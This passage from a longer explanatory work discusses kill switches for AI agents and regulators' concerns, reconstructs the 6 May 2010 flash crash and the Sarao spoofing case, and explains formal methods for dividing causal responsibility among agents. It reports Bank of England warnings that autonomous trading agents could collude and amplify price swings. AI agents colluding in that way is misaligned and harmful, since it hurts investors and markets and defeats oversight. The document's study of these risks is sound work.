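A method for stopping an agent also has to work when the agent's owner does not cooperate. Wikipedia could block TomWikiAssist whatever its operator did to the code, because the block applied to the account rather than the agent. Banks, payment companies and websites can also cut off an agent's access without its owner's help. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that some financial institutions already restrict outside agents' access to customers' accounts. These restrictions protect the institutions but also shut out customers whose agents have done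 nothing wrong.

The developer of a widely used model could halt agents belonging to thousands of owners at once. Some agents would be in the middle of a task. For example, a booking agent might have cancelled a patient's appointment but not yet found a new one. A safer stop would block new actions and give people a list of unfinished tasks.

In June 2026, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned that AI agents responding in the same way to the same event could amplify a market fall. In *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), she asked whether markets would need something like circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. The Bank is running simulations with other central banks to find out which features of agents make them herd. Breeden also doubted that a human could realistically approve everything agents do, and Citigroup's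 711 warnings suggest that such approval may not be very useful anyway. By the end of September, the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, was calling for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation, according to *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026).

In a 2024 speech, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, said that trading algorithms need internal limits and a kill switch, and that the trading manager is responsible for any harm they do (quoted in Global Trading, *Monsters in the deep?*). In October 2025, he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that point (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026, he was warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify price swings and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski,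 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

These statements are compatible because the later one is about what agents could do. Hall's committee still considers the use of AI agents in the most critical financial functions to be limited. Business Quarter reports that in a survey of financial firms published in October 2026, 46% of respondents had agents that could act within set restrictions, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The committee also noted that harm could arise even if every agent worked as intended, in which case perhaps no firm would see a reason to use its own kill switch.

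Breeden's speech leaves open who would order a market-wide stop, what would trigger it and who could restart trading. A fall in prices is the obvious trigger, since exchanges already measure it, but a halt based on prices stops human traders as well. Halting only the AI agents would require exchanges to know which orders came from them. Hall's warning about the supply of buyers and sellers implies that agents might by then be doing much of the buying. If so, switching them all off in a falling market could push prices down further.

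## Reconstructing the flash crash of 6 May 2010

After a system stops, investigators have to combine many parties' records into one sequence to work out what happened. They have done this more thoroughly for the flash crash of 6 May 2010 than for almost any other failure of interacting programs. That afternoon, US share prices fell 5% to 6% in less than five minutes and recovered most of the loss within another fifteen, and no news explained either movement. Regulators traced the crash to a single sale by a mutual fund. Five years later, US authorities charged a London trader who had no part in that sale. He is the only person they have punished in connection with the crash.

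### Futures, order books and fast traders

The crash began in the market for a futures contract called the E-mini, which follows the S&P 500 share index. Its buyer gains $50 for each point the index rises and loses $50 for each point it falls. With the index near 1,100, one contract was equivalent to about $55,000 of shares. An investor who owns shares can insure against a fall in price by selling E-minis, because a gain on the futures would offset the loss on the shares. SPY, an exchange-traded fund, follows the same index, so its price normally moves with the E-mini's.

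Unmatched orders wait in the order book, which lists how many contracts people are offering to buy or sell at each price. A market is liquid if it can absorb a large trade without much change in price. Much of the trading in E-minis came from high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell very often and hold few contracts for long. These firms trade with buyers and sellers who arrive at different moments and so cannot trade directly with each other. But they do not want to keep what they buy, so somebody else eventually has to buy it from them.

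### From one sale to a market-wide fall

Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, published their findings on 30 September 2010. FOW's trade-press article *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* gives most of the figures.

| Time (US Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| By 2:30 p.m. | The Dow Jones index is down about 2.5% on fears of a European government default. Waiting orders to buy E-minis have shrunk from $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion. |
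| 2:32 | A mutual fund's program starts selling 75,000 E-minis, worth $4.1 billion. |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 of the 3,300 contracts they have built up. E-minis fall about 3%. |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts, mostly with one another. E-minis fall another 1.7%. |
| 2:45:28 | Only $58 million of buy orders remain. The exchange's software pauses E-mini trading for five seconds. |
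| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and E-minis soon begin to recover. |
| 2:45 to 3:00 | Some individual shares collapse, a few of them to a penny. |
| 2:51 | The mutual fund's program finishes. |

The seller was Waddell & Reed, a Kansas fund company that wanted to hedge its shareholdings. Each minute, its program set its sales target at 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly it was selling. This can be a cautious rule, since a seller who stays at 9% of the volume should not overwhelm the buyers.

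But volume includes trades between firms that are only passing contracts along. If such firms trade the same contracts back and forth and raise the volume from 10,000 a minute to 30,000, the program raises its sales from 900 a minute to 2,700, although no new buyer has arrived. Like the stock rule in the test-kit case, the program responded to a number that its own actions had helped to change.

In the 15 seconds before the pause, the high-frequency traders traded 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all trading, but together they ended up with only about 200 more contracts than they had started with. Volume had become misleading, because the market looked busy even though its waiting buy orders had fallen to less than 1% of the morning's level.

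Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, spread the fall to shares. They bought E-minis, which had become cheap, and sold SPY or the shares in the index. Many firms' trading programs then shut down automatically, and the people in charge had to decide whether the prices they saw were real. Some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Others worried that the exchanges would later cancel some of their trades, leaving them with only one half of a deal. Many firms bid less or stopped bidding.

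Some sell orders then met the only bids left, stub quotes. These are prices far from the market price, such as a penny, that certain dealers had posted to meet a duty to quote at all times, never expecting anyone to accept them. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, and were back at $39.51 a minute later.

Slowing trading on one exchange may have made price falls worse on others. CME Group, which owns the futures exchange, points out that shares in Procter & Gamble, 3M and Accenture kept falling after E-minis had started to rise. The New York Stock Exchange had switched all three to a slower form of trading, and orders went to other venues that may have had fewer buyers. CME had an interest in directing attention away from its own market, but the times it gives are easy to check.

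After the market closed, the exchanges and FINRA, the industry body that oversees brokers, cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. If a share had been at $40, someone who sold it for $15 got it back, but someone who sold it for $17 bore the loss. The exchanges and FINRA had thus decided who would pay long before anyone had established a cause. One reason traders had withdrawn from the market was that they didn't know what the cutoff for cancelling trades would be. The exchanges introduced a clearer procedure that September.

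### How much the sale explains

The SEC and CFTC staff named the mutual fund's sale as the main trigger, on a day when the market was already turbulent and short of buyers. CME replied that the sale was a legitimate hedge and was only 1.3% of the 5.7 million E-minis traded that day, and less than 9% of the volume while the fund was selling.

Both percentages are accurate, but they compare the sale with volume, which is the wrong measure for the same reason that it was the wrong one for the program to follow. The number of contracts that needed a lasting owner matters more. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors reducing their holdings sold about 80,000 contracts net, and investors buying to keep bought about 50,000. Waddell & Reed sold about 35,000 in that time, which was 44% of the net selling and more than the whole 30,000-contract shortfall in buying.

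CME's better argument was that Waddell & Reed made more than half of its sales as prices rose. By 2:45 the program had sold 35,000 contracts in about thirteen and a half minutes, or 2,600 a minute. It sold the other 40,000 in the five and a half minutes after the pause, at about 7,300 a minute. If selling at that faster rate were enough to cause a crash, prices could not have recovered while it continued. The firm had also made a sale of similar size within the previous year without causing a crash, although it spread that sale over about five hours and used people as well as a program.

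So the sale was not sufficient by itself, but it may still have been a but-for cause, given how few buyers were left at 2:32. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) presents a simulation in which a large sale of this kind, in similar conditions, produces a crash without any news. It also compares the day with 9 August 2011, when markets were under similar strain and the futures exchange handled a record number of messages, but no crash followed. This suggests that strain and heavy traffic were not sufficient either, though it is only one day. The simulation shows only that the staff's explanation could be right, and nobody can rerun 6 May without the sale to test it.

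### What the high-frequency traders did

In another paper called *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) tested whether high-frequency traders behaved unusually that afternoon, as their critics tend to assume. They used CFTC records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, which identified the accounts on both sides. From more than 15,000 accounts, they picked out those that traded throughout the day while holding little, and classed the 16 most active as high-frequency traders. They then measured how those accounts' holdings moved with the price, second by second, over the three ordinary days beforehand, and checked whether the pattern changed during the crash.

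The high-frequency trading firms did not change their trading pattern during the crash. They had always tended to buy as prices rose and sell as they fell, and they never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them. Slower intermediaries, who normally buy when prices fall, changed their pattern. All the intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed an order to sell 75,000.

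Trading that "did not change" during the crash could still have made it worse, even if the same habit is harmless on an ordinary day. Selling 2,000 contracts into a falling market adds to the fall whether or not the seller does the same every week. Kirilenko and colleagues measured how holdings and prices moved together but drew no conclusion about which drove the other.

Their paper also gives the regulators less independent support than it appears to. All four authors had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors, and the staff report's account of the E-mini market drew on an early version of their analysis. The data covered only completed trades, so the paper could not identify traders who placed orders and then cancelled them.

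### When the link between markets broke

Waddell & Reed sold its contracts in one market, but arbitrageurs normally connect that market to others. When E-minis become cheap compared with SPY, arbitrageurs buy E-minis and sell SPY, so people who want to buy SPY indirectly help absorb the futures sale. Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash*, published in *Management Science*, argues that this link broke down, leaving the seller with only the buyers in the E-mini market, at great cost to itself.

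Menkveld and Yueshen had Waddell & Reed's own trading records and snapshots of the order book taken every 25 milliseconds. They found large price differences between the two markets before and after the pause, which arbitrageurs would ordinarily have traded away. This is compatible with the staff report, in which arbitrageurs at first passed the selling on and were later unable or unwilling to buy enough. It does not show whether the fast price moves or the arbitrageurs' withdrawal came first, since a price that moves too fast to trade on would also drive arbitrageurs away. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive". If they are right, the practical lesson is to watch the link between markets more closely, as Yueshen recommends in *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, an INSEAD Knowledge article for general readers.

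The split of trading between venues also mattered for individual funds and shares. A study summarised in the CFA Institute's *Exchange Traded Funds Market Structure and the Flash Crash* found that measures of how widely trading was dispersed across venues help explain the most extreme price movements.

The recovery also has two explanations. According to the staff report, the five-second pause helped by giving traders time to reassess. But Aldrich and colleagues found that public reports of SPY trades had been arriving increasingly late since the crash began. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the rules required a label marking the reports as late, and prices began to recover immediately afterwards. Traders may have returned because they could now tell which prices were out of date. Aldrich and colleagues describe this part of their work as preliminary, and because the label appeared shortly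 after the pause, the timing alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

### The case against Navinder Sarao

In April 2015, the CFTC and the US Department of Justice accused Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from London, of helping to cause the crash by spoofing. A spoofer places orders he intends to cancel before anyone accepts them, so that other traders see more supply or demand than exists. In November 2016, Sarao pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) summarises a civil order he also accepted, which banned him from trading and required him to pay a $25.7 million penalty and give up another $12.9 million. In January 2020, a judge in Chicago sentenced him to the four months he had already spent in a British jail and a year of home confinement. Prosecutors had asked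 for leniency because he had helped them with other cases.

Sarao's program usually kept four to six very large sell orders in the order book, at least three or four price steps above the lowest asking price. Whenever the price moved, the program moved the orders too, so that almost none of them could be filled. On 6 May it ran for over four hours and changed its orders more than 81,000 times, but traded only 81 contracts. By the end, the orders were worth $170 million to $200 million and made up 20% to 29% of all sell orders in the book.

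The civil order finds that Sarao "contributed to" an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders, not that he caused the crash. For the steps from the imbalance to the crash, it relies on the regulators' preliminary findings of May 2010, in which the imbalance contributed to a loss of liquidity that, together with other events, contributed to the crash. Each "contributed to" means only that one thing was among the influences on the next, not that it was necessary, and the order does not quantify any of these influences. Sarao admitted to all this in a settlement, so no court heard the causal claim argued.

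The claim that the imbalance caused the loss of liquidity is doubtful. Experts for the government had concluded that imbalances deep in the order book, well away from the best price, significantly affect later prices. Aldrich and colleagues tested this on several sample days, using every change to the ten best prices on each side of the book. They found little or no relationship, and any effect they did find was tiny. They concluded that Sarao was probably not a but-for cause of the crash, and that even if he was, he could not have foreseen it. They conceded that some traders' programs may have reacted to orders that deep in the book, which nobody can rule out without seeing the programs.

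The timing also counts against the government's theory. Sarao's program cancelled its orders at 2:40 p.m. New York time, and prices began their steepest fall a minute or two later. If those orders had been holding the price down, removing them should have eased the pressure somewhat. The orders might already have scared off buyers who did not return, but the civil order contains no evidence of that.

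An investigator could easily get this sequence wrong. The CFTC gives the time of the cancellation as 1:40 p.m., which is Chicago time because the exchange was there. The cancellation came eight minutes after Waddell & Reed's sale started, but anyone who took 1:40 for New York time would put it 52 minutes before. A manuscript of the paper by Kirilenko and colleagues contains a similar error where it quotes the staff report, labelling the start of the sale as Chicago time.

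### Causes and wrongdoing

The explanations compete less than they seem to, because they answer different questions with different records.

| Explanation | Records | Method | What the records leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large sale in a thin market (SEC and CFTC staff) | Futures trades by account, summaries of the order book, traders' own accounts | Reconstructing the sequence of events | The detail of orders that never traded |
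| High-frequency traders kept to their habits (Kirilenko and colleagues) | Four days of E-mini trades by account | Comparing the crash with three ordinary days | Cancelled orders, and trading in shares |
| Broken links between markets (Menkveld and Yueshen) | The seller's records, and the order book every 25 milliseconds | Comparing prices across markets | Changes to the book between one picture and the next |
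| Spoofing (CFTC) | Sarao's own orders | Linking imbalances in the book to later prices | How other traders' programs reacted |
| The sale, and probably not the spoofing (Aldrich and colleagues) | Every change to the ten best prices on each side | Testing imbalances against later prices, and a simulation | Who placed each order |

Nearly everything that people have blamed for the crash also happened at other times without a crash. Waddell & Reed had made sales of that size before, high-frequency traders had passed contracts among themselves every day, and Sarao went on to attempt manipulation tens of thousands of times over the following five years. Investigators therefore do better to ask what part each party played on the day, because asking whether its conduct could have caused a crash will get a weak answer every time.

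The background conditions were fear about European debt, a thin order book and the division of trading among many venues. They had existed for hours or years and made a crash possible without setting one off. The most likely trigger is Waddell & Reed's sale, which began nine minutes before the steep fall and was large enough to account for the shortage of buyers. The amplifiers, which made the fall faster or spread it further, included the high-frequency traders' reselling, the arbitrageurs' sales of shares, the automatic shutdowns and the 9% rule that Waddell & Reed's sale followed. The sale was therefore both a trigger and an amplifier. A slower program might have sold the same 75,000 contracts that afternoon with much less damage.

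A wrongful act can play any of these parts or none. If Sarao's orders had any effect, they were most likely a background condition, one of several reasons the order book looked so lopsided by 2:30. The orders were illegal because he meant to cancel them, whether or not they contributed to the crash.

This is why the authorities punished Sarao and not Waddell & Reed, the firm whose sale they had named as the trigger. Waddell & Reed had a genuine reason to sell, and no rule required its program to account for the price. Choosing such a program was also routine. According to CFTC testimony, an investor picks one from a drop-down menu with a few clicks. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* describes the order as large but basically unremarkable for a firm that had made similar trades for decades.

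The selling firm could have done otherwise, which is Thompson's test of fault, because it had earlier taken about five hours over a similar sale. Using a faster method when buyers were already scarce looks careless in hindsight, though few people in 2010 had reason to expect it to cause a crash. The staff report did not name the firm, so the press identified it. Regulators responded to the sale mostly by introducing new trading halts. That was sensible, but it left the public with one man to blame and an exaggerated idea of what he had done.

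### The records that investigators lacked

Investigators could reconstruct the futures side of the crash in detail because all E-mini trading took place on one exchange, which recorded every account. The fall in individual shares is much less well understood. Share trading was spread across many venues, and the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes patchy records. One system covered orders for some shares, another covered options, and a third, which could identify customers, held only completed trades. The systems often had no common field for matching an order in one to a trade in another, so combining their records was slow and error-prone.

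The 2010 report overlooked Sarao even though the exchange had stored his orders along with everyone else's, in order-book data that Aldrich and colleagues later bought. The regulators' staff were looking for whoever had traded the most, and Sarao's program had traded only 81 contracts. They had published only summary figures for the order book, which did not accurately show the imbalance in question.

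On 26 May 2010, less than three weeks after the crash, the SEC proposed a single record of US share and options trading. It adopted the rule in 2012 and approved a detailed plan in 2016, and the exchanges reported in July 2024 that the record, called the Consolidated Audit Trail, was complete. Brokers and exchanges report every order they create, pass on, change, cancel or carry out. Each firm gives the order its own number, and when one firm passes an order to another, a central database links the two numbers. An investigator can follow an order through several brokers to the exchange where it traded. The messaging agent's to-do list in the clinic company's second incident lacked this kind of link.

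The audit trail would help a great deal to explain why Accenture's shares fell to a penny. It would help much less to explain how the crash started, because it does not cover futures and so would not include Waddell & Reed's sale or Sarao's spoofing. An investigator would still have to combine it with records from the futures exchange, which a different regulator oversees.

### Who pays for the audit trail

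In 2016, the SEC expected the audit trail to cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The first budget for 2025 was over $248 million, more than four times that estimate, and after cuts the 2026 budget is about $156 million. Costs are higher than expected mainly because there is more data. The plan allowed for 14.6 trillion records a year, but the system took in 154 trillion in 2024. Dividing the first 2025 budget by the 2024 volume gives about $1.60 per million records, less than the $3.80 implied by the original estimates.

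Privacy has been as contentious as cost. Randall (2026) reports in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* that the American Securities Association, a trade group, has called the database "a honeypot of sensitive investor information". The SEC has gradually removed the personal details, and since January 2026 the exchanges have not had to collect customers' names, addresses or years of birth. Regulators can still use a code to follow one customer's trading across several brokers, but they have to ask a broker who the customer is. This arrangement resembles the number plates that Chan and colleagues suggest for AI agents. It protects investors if someone steals the database, but it delays inquiries that need a customer's name.

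In July 2025, a federal appeals court in Atlanta rejected the SEC's 2023 plan for funding the audit trail as arbitrary but left the audit trail itself in place, according to Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Securities Wins Case Over SEC Audit Trail Funding* (2025) adds that the court suspended its ruling to give the SEC time to redo the economic analysis. The plan's main defect was that the SEC had not justified letting exchanges pass their share of the costs on to brokers.

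In March 2026, the SEC approved a temporary replacement funding model. FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model* explains that the model divides the fee for each trade equally among the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker. Within days, the American Securities Association and the trading firm Citadel Securities challenged the model in the same court and asked it to block the fees until it ruled. SIFMA's *ASA and Citadel Securities v. SEC* (2026) lists a supporting brief or other outside submission on that request in May. A separate lawsuit in Texas disputes whether the SEC had the power to require the audit trail.

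On 20 November 2026, the SEC proposed to end the argument over fees by taking over the audit trail and asking Congress to fund it. Under the current rule, 29 exchanges and associations are jointly responsible for it, and Randall reports a long-standing complaint that this arrangement gave nobody enough reason to control costs. Responsibility for the audit trail had itself become a problem of many hands. If the SEC took charge, a single body would be answerable for the cost and the security of the data. But the quality of the evidence after the next crash would depend partly on how much Congress had agreed to spend.

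Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) lists exchanges, brokers' groups and Citadel among the supporters of public funding. The proposal, which is open for comment until 25 January 2027, would also require firms to keep most of their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time. Two firms' clocks could therefore differ by up to 100 milliseconds, and an investigator who had only their timestamps could not be sure which firm had acted first if the recorded times were closer together than that. In the last seconds before the pause in 2010, high-frequency traders were trading about 1,800 E-minis a second, so some 180 contracts could change hands in 100 milliseconds.

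## Calculating how much each party contributed

Investigators of the flash crash argued mainly about which acts had mattered. A forum that wants to divide a loss, or to decide whose conduct to examine first, may also need to know how much each act mattered. Several methods can calculate this, but they produce different results even in very simple cases.

Suppose three trading programs with different owners sell at the same moment. Program A sells 6 units, B sells 5 and C sells 4, and the price crashes if total sales reach 9. Together they sell 15, so the price crashes. Without A, the total would still have been 9. Without B it would have been 10, and without C it would have been 11. Because the crash is overdetermined, none of the three is a but-for cause, and a forum that relied on the but-for test would have to conclude that none of them caused the crash.

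### Finding causes when no single act was necessary

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of cause that handles such cases, which Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, compares with the tests lawyers use. An investigator first builds a causal model. This is a list of variables, such as whether A sold, with a rule for how each one depends on the others, such as "the price crashes if sales reach 9". An act is then a cause of an outcome if it passes four checks:

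1. The act and the outcome both happened.
2. Some change to the other parties' conduct would make the act decisive, so that the outcome happens with the act and does not happen without it.
3. With that change in place, the act still produces the outcome even if the investigator puts any of the steps between them back to how they really were.
4. The description of the act includes nothing irrelevant, such as a sneeze at the same moment.

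If program B had not sold, A and C together would still have sold 10 units and crashed the price, but C alone would not have. A is therefore a cause, and the same reasoning makes B and C causes too.

The third check excludes acts that came too late. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern (2004) describe two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. Both aim perfectly, but Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. If the model includes only who threw, both throws are causes. If it also includes whose rock hit the bottle, Billy's throw fails the check. It would be decisive only if Suzy had not thrown. But his rock did not actually hit the bottle, and once the investigator restores that fact to the model, his throw no longer breaks the bottle. If C had sold a second after A and B had already crashed the price, C would likewise not be a cause. An investigator can show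 this only with records precise enough to put the sales in order.

Halpern later tightened the definition in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), which lets an investigator hold other parties' actions fixed only as they actually happened. Under this version, A alone is not a cause, because the price still crashes if B and C sell as they did. Any two of the programs together are a cause, so each program is part of a cause. Halpern observes that what people call causes in everyday speech are often parts of causes in this sense.

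### From cause to degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern wanted to distinguish a voter in an 11–0 election from a voter in a 6–5 election, since both are causes of the result. Their degree of responsibility is

1 ÷ (*k* + 1)

where *k* is the smallest number of other changes that would make the party decisive. A party that is not a cause has a degree of 0. In the 6–5 election, each winning voter is already decisive, so *k* is 0 and the degree is 1. In the 11–0 election, five others would have to switch sides first, so the degree is 1/6. Each of the three programs becomes decisive if one other stays out, which gives all of them a degree of 1/2.

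The degree falls as more people join in. If the vote were 1,001–0, each voter's degree would be 1/501. That figure is a reasonable description of how redundant each vote was, but using it to reduce each voter's fault would revive the excuse, which Thompson rejected, that the other clerk would have approved the orders anyway. The measure may be more useful to engineers. Chockler and Halpern suggest using it to test fault tolerance. If a component has a degree of 1 for keeping a system running, the failure of that component alone would stop the system. If the degree is 1/3, the system can survive any two failures.

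### Adding what each party believed

Responsibility in this sense depends on what happened, regardless of what the parties knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a separate measure, the degree of blame. It is a party's average degree of responsibility across the situations it thought possible before acting, weighted by how likely it thought each was.

Suppose C's owner thought there was a 70% chance that neither of the other programs would sell, a 20% chance that exactly one would and a 10% chance that both would. If C sold alone, there would be no crash and C's degree of responsibility would be 0. With one other seller, C would be decisive and its degree would be 1. If both other programs sold too, C's degree would be 1/2.

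Degree of blame = 0.7 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.25

A party's degree of blame can differ widely from its degree of responsibility. If only one rifle in a firing squad of ten has a live bullet, the marksman who has it bears a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0. Because nobody knows which rifle it is, all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

A forum also has to choose between the beliefs a person actually held and those they should have held. A doctor who has never heard of a drug's side effect has a degree of blame of 0 if the patient dies of it. If the side effect was well documented, a lawyer would argue that the court should use the beliefs the doctor ought to have had, which would make the degree of blame high. The formula works with either set of beliefs but doesn't determine which is right. In the test-kit case, the clerk and the head of operations would have very different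 degrees of blame even on their actual beliefs, because the clerk's screen gave little reason to expect a loss, while the head of operations had a written warning.

### Dividing the outcome into shares

The three degrees of responsibility add up to 1.5, so a forum can't use them directly as shares. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, gives shares that add up to the whole. The calculation treats the three programs as selling one after another in a random order, and assigns the crash to whichever program takes total sales to 9. No program can do this alone and any two can, so the second program to sell always does it. Each program sells second in two of the six possible orders, so each gets a share of 1/3.

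In general, party *i*'s share is

Σ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! ÷ *n*! × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

The sum covers every group *S* of the other parties, including the empty group. Here *n* is the number of parties, |*S*| is the number in the group, and *v* is 1 if a group's sales are enough for a crash and 0 otherwise. Adding A changes *v* only for the groups {B} and {C}, which each have a weight of 1/6.

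A sold 50% more than C but gets the same share. The size of a sale affects the shares only if it changes who can tip the market into a crash, which depends on how many units must be sold to cause one.

| Units needed for a crash | But-for causes | Degrees of responsibility (A, B, C) | Shapley shares (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | None | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| 10 | A | 1, 1/2, 1/2 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
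| 12 | A, B and C | 1, 1, 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

If a crash needs 10 units instead of 9, A's Shapley share doubles, even though nobody acted differently. In a real market, nobody knows this threshold precisely enough to calculate these shares. Regulators know how many contracts Waddell & Reed sold on 6 May 2010, but not how many fewer would have prevented the crash.

A failure to act counts as a contribution only if the investigator includes it in the model. Suppose a fourth program, D, could have bought 7 units but did not. If it had, net sales would have been 8 and the price would not have crashed. If the model includes D's choice, D is a but-for cause with a degree of responsibility of 1, higher than any seller's. Its Shapley share is 1/2, and each seller's falls to 1/6. If the model leaves D out, D's share is zero. Whether D belongs in the model depends on whether anyone was entitled to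 expect it to buy.

The shares also depend on who counts as one party. Suppose a single firm owns both B and C. If the firm counts as one party, it gets the whole share and A gets nothing, because the firm's 9 units were enough for a crash and A's 6 made no difference. If a forum instead calculates a share for each program and then adds up each owner's shares, the firm gets 2/3 and A gets 1/3. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) recommends this order for AI agents, scoring each component's contribution first and then mapping the components to the parties behind them. With Shapley shares, a firm could then lower its total by splitting its trading between two programs.

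### What each method gives up

*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) compares several methods of attributing blame in teams of agents that share a goal. The loss to be divided is the gap between how well a team did on average and how well it could have done. Four of the methods give very different totals for the three programs if avoiding a crash is treated as their shared goal.

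| Method | How it works | Each program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | How much the party could have improved the result by itself | 0 | 0 |
| Average participation | For every possible group, split what the group could have improved equally among members who can make a difference, then average over the groups | 4/21 | 4/7 |
| Shapley value | Average over all orders of joining | 1/3 | 1 |
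| Banzhaf index | Average over all groups of other parties, weighted equally | 1/2 | 3/2 |

Marginal contribution gives no program any blame for the crash, because none could have prevented it alone. If the crash had required 12 units, any one of the three programs could have prevented it alone, so each would get the full blame, and the total would be three times the loss. The Banzhaf index can also produce total blame greater than the loss.

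Shapley values add up to the whole loss, but they can penalise good conduct. Suppose the clinic company's purchasing agent is careless and a checking agent reviews its orders. If the checking agent trusts the purchasing agent, the pair saves the company $4,000 a week. If it rechecks everything, the pair saves $5,000, so rechecking is the right response to a careless partner. With a careful partner, trust would save $10,000 and rechecking would still save $5,000.

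If the checking agent trusts a careless partner, it could add $1,000 by rechecking, but nothing if the partner became careful first. Its Shapley blame is the average, $500. If it rechecks instead, it is already making the best choice for a careless partner, but it would waste $5,000 if the partner became careful. Its blame is then $2,500, five times as much, even though rechecking is the better decision. Average participation avoids this problem here, assigning about $1,330 of blame for trusting and $830 for rechecking, but it leaves part of the loss unassigned.

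Triantafyllou and colleagues proved that no method can divide the whole loss, treat identical contributors alike, assign no blame to parties that make no difference, and also never blame a party more for performing better. A company that will use the scores to adjust its agents should probably leave some of the loss unassigned, because the agents might otherwise learn to perform worse.

They also considered what to do when an investigator is unsure how an agent behaves. In their simulations, using a best guess tended to over-blame agents, and more so as the uncertainty grew. They propose assigning each agent the lowest blame consistent with what the investigator knows, following the jurist William Blackstone's principle that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent to suffer. However, this rule rewards poor record-keeping, so a forum has good reason not to give the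 benefit of the doubt to an operator that kept the logs and lost them.

### Decisions made in sequence

The three programs sold at the same moment, but AI agents usually act in turn, each responding to what it can see of the others' actions. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) showed that the standard definitions of actual causality produce odd causes in such cases.

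In one example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's water. An assassin sees this and poisons the wine instead, and the victim dies. Under Halpern's modified definition, the bodyguard's choice is a cause of death, because the victim would have lived if the antidote had been in the wine and the assassin had still poisoned the wine. But the assassin poisoned the wine only because he had seen the antidote go into the water, so the bodyguard could not have changed the outcome.

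Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore add two conditions. An action can be part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information in the imagined version of events as it actually had. The cause and the imagined circumstances together must also contain nothing unnecessary. The bodyguard's choice fails because the assassin's action alone is enough to explain the death.

They also removed a perverse effect of Chockler and Halpern's formula, which let an agent's own backup plans reduce its degree of responsibility. Suppose an assassin poisons a drink and would otherwise have poisoned it a minute later. Under the old formula, the backup plan lowers the assassin's degree of responsibility from 1 to 1/2, because an investigator must change two actions to save the victim. In the new version, it stays at 1. The same correction would apply to a trading program set to place a second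 sell order if the first did not go through.

To see how much the definitions matter, they simulated a card game in which the agents took up to 12 actions. In most games, at least two actions violated the condition about information under Halpern's definition. Correcting for both conditions changed the agents' degrees of responsibility, and the largest total change was between 50% and 112%, depending on the method. The choice of definition alone could therefore substantially change how an inquiry divides responsibility.

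An early action often affects the outcome through what others do later. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) separates this part of an action's effect from the rest. In a simulated sepsis case, a clinician follows an AI's recommendation at step 10 and the treatment fails. Had the clinician overridden it, the treatment would have had an 82% chance of success. About 46% of the effect of overriding comes from how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards, and about 54% from the change in the patient's condition. The paper uses the Shapley value to divide the 46% between the clinician and the AI. A forum could use this breakdown to see whether one bad recommendation did the damage directly or later decisions failed to correct it.

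### When chance plays a part

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) extends Shapley shares to outcomes that depend partly on luck. Two driverless cars approach a snowy junction, neither brakes, and they collide. Either car might have failed to stop even if it had braked. The chance of a crash would have been 0.2 if only the first car had braked, 0.6 if only the second had, and 0.12 if both had, because a crash would then have required both to fail to stop.

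First car's share = ½ × (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64

Second car's share = ½ × (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.6) = 0.24

The shares add up to 0.88. The missing 0.12 is the risk that would have remained if both cars had done their best, so it belongs to neither. Both cars behaved identically, but the first gets the larger share because it was better able to stop.

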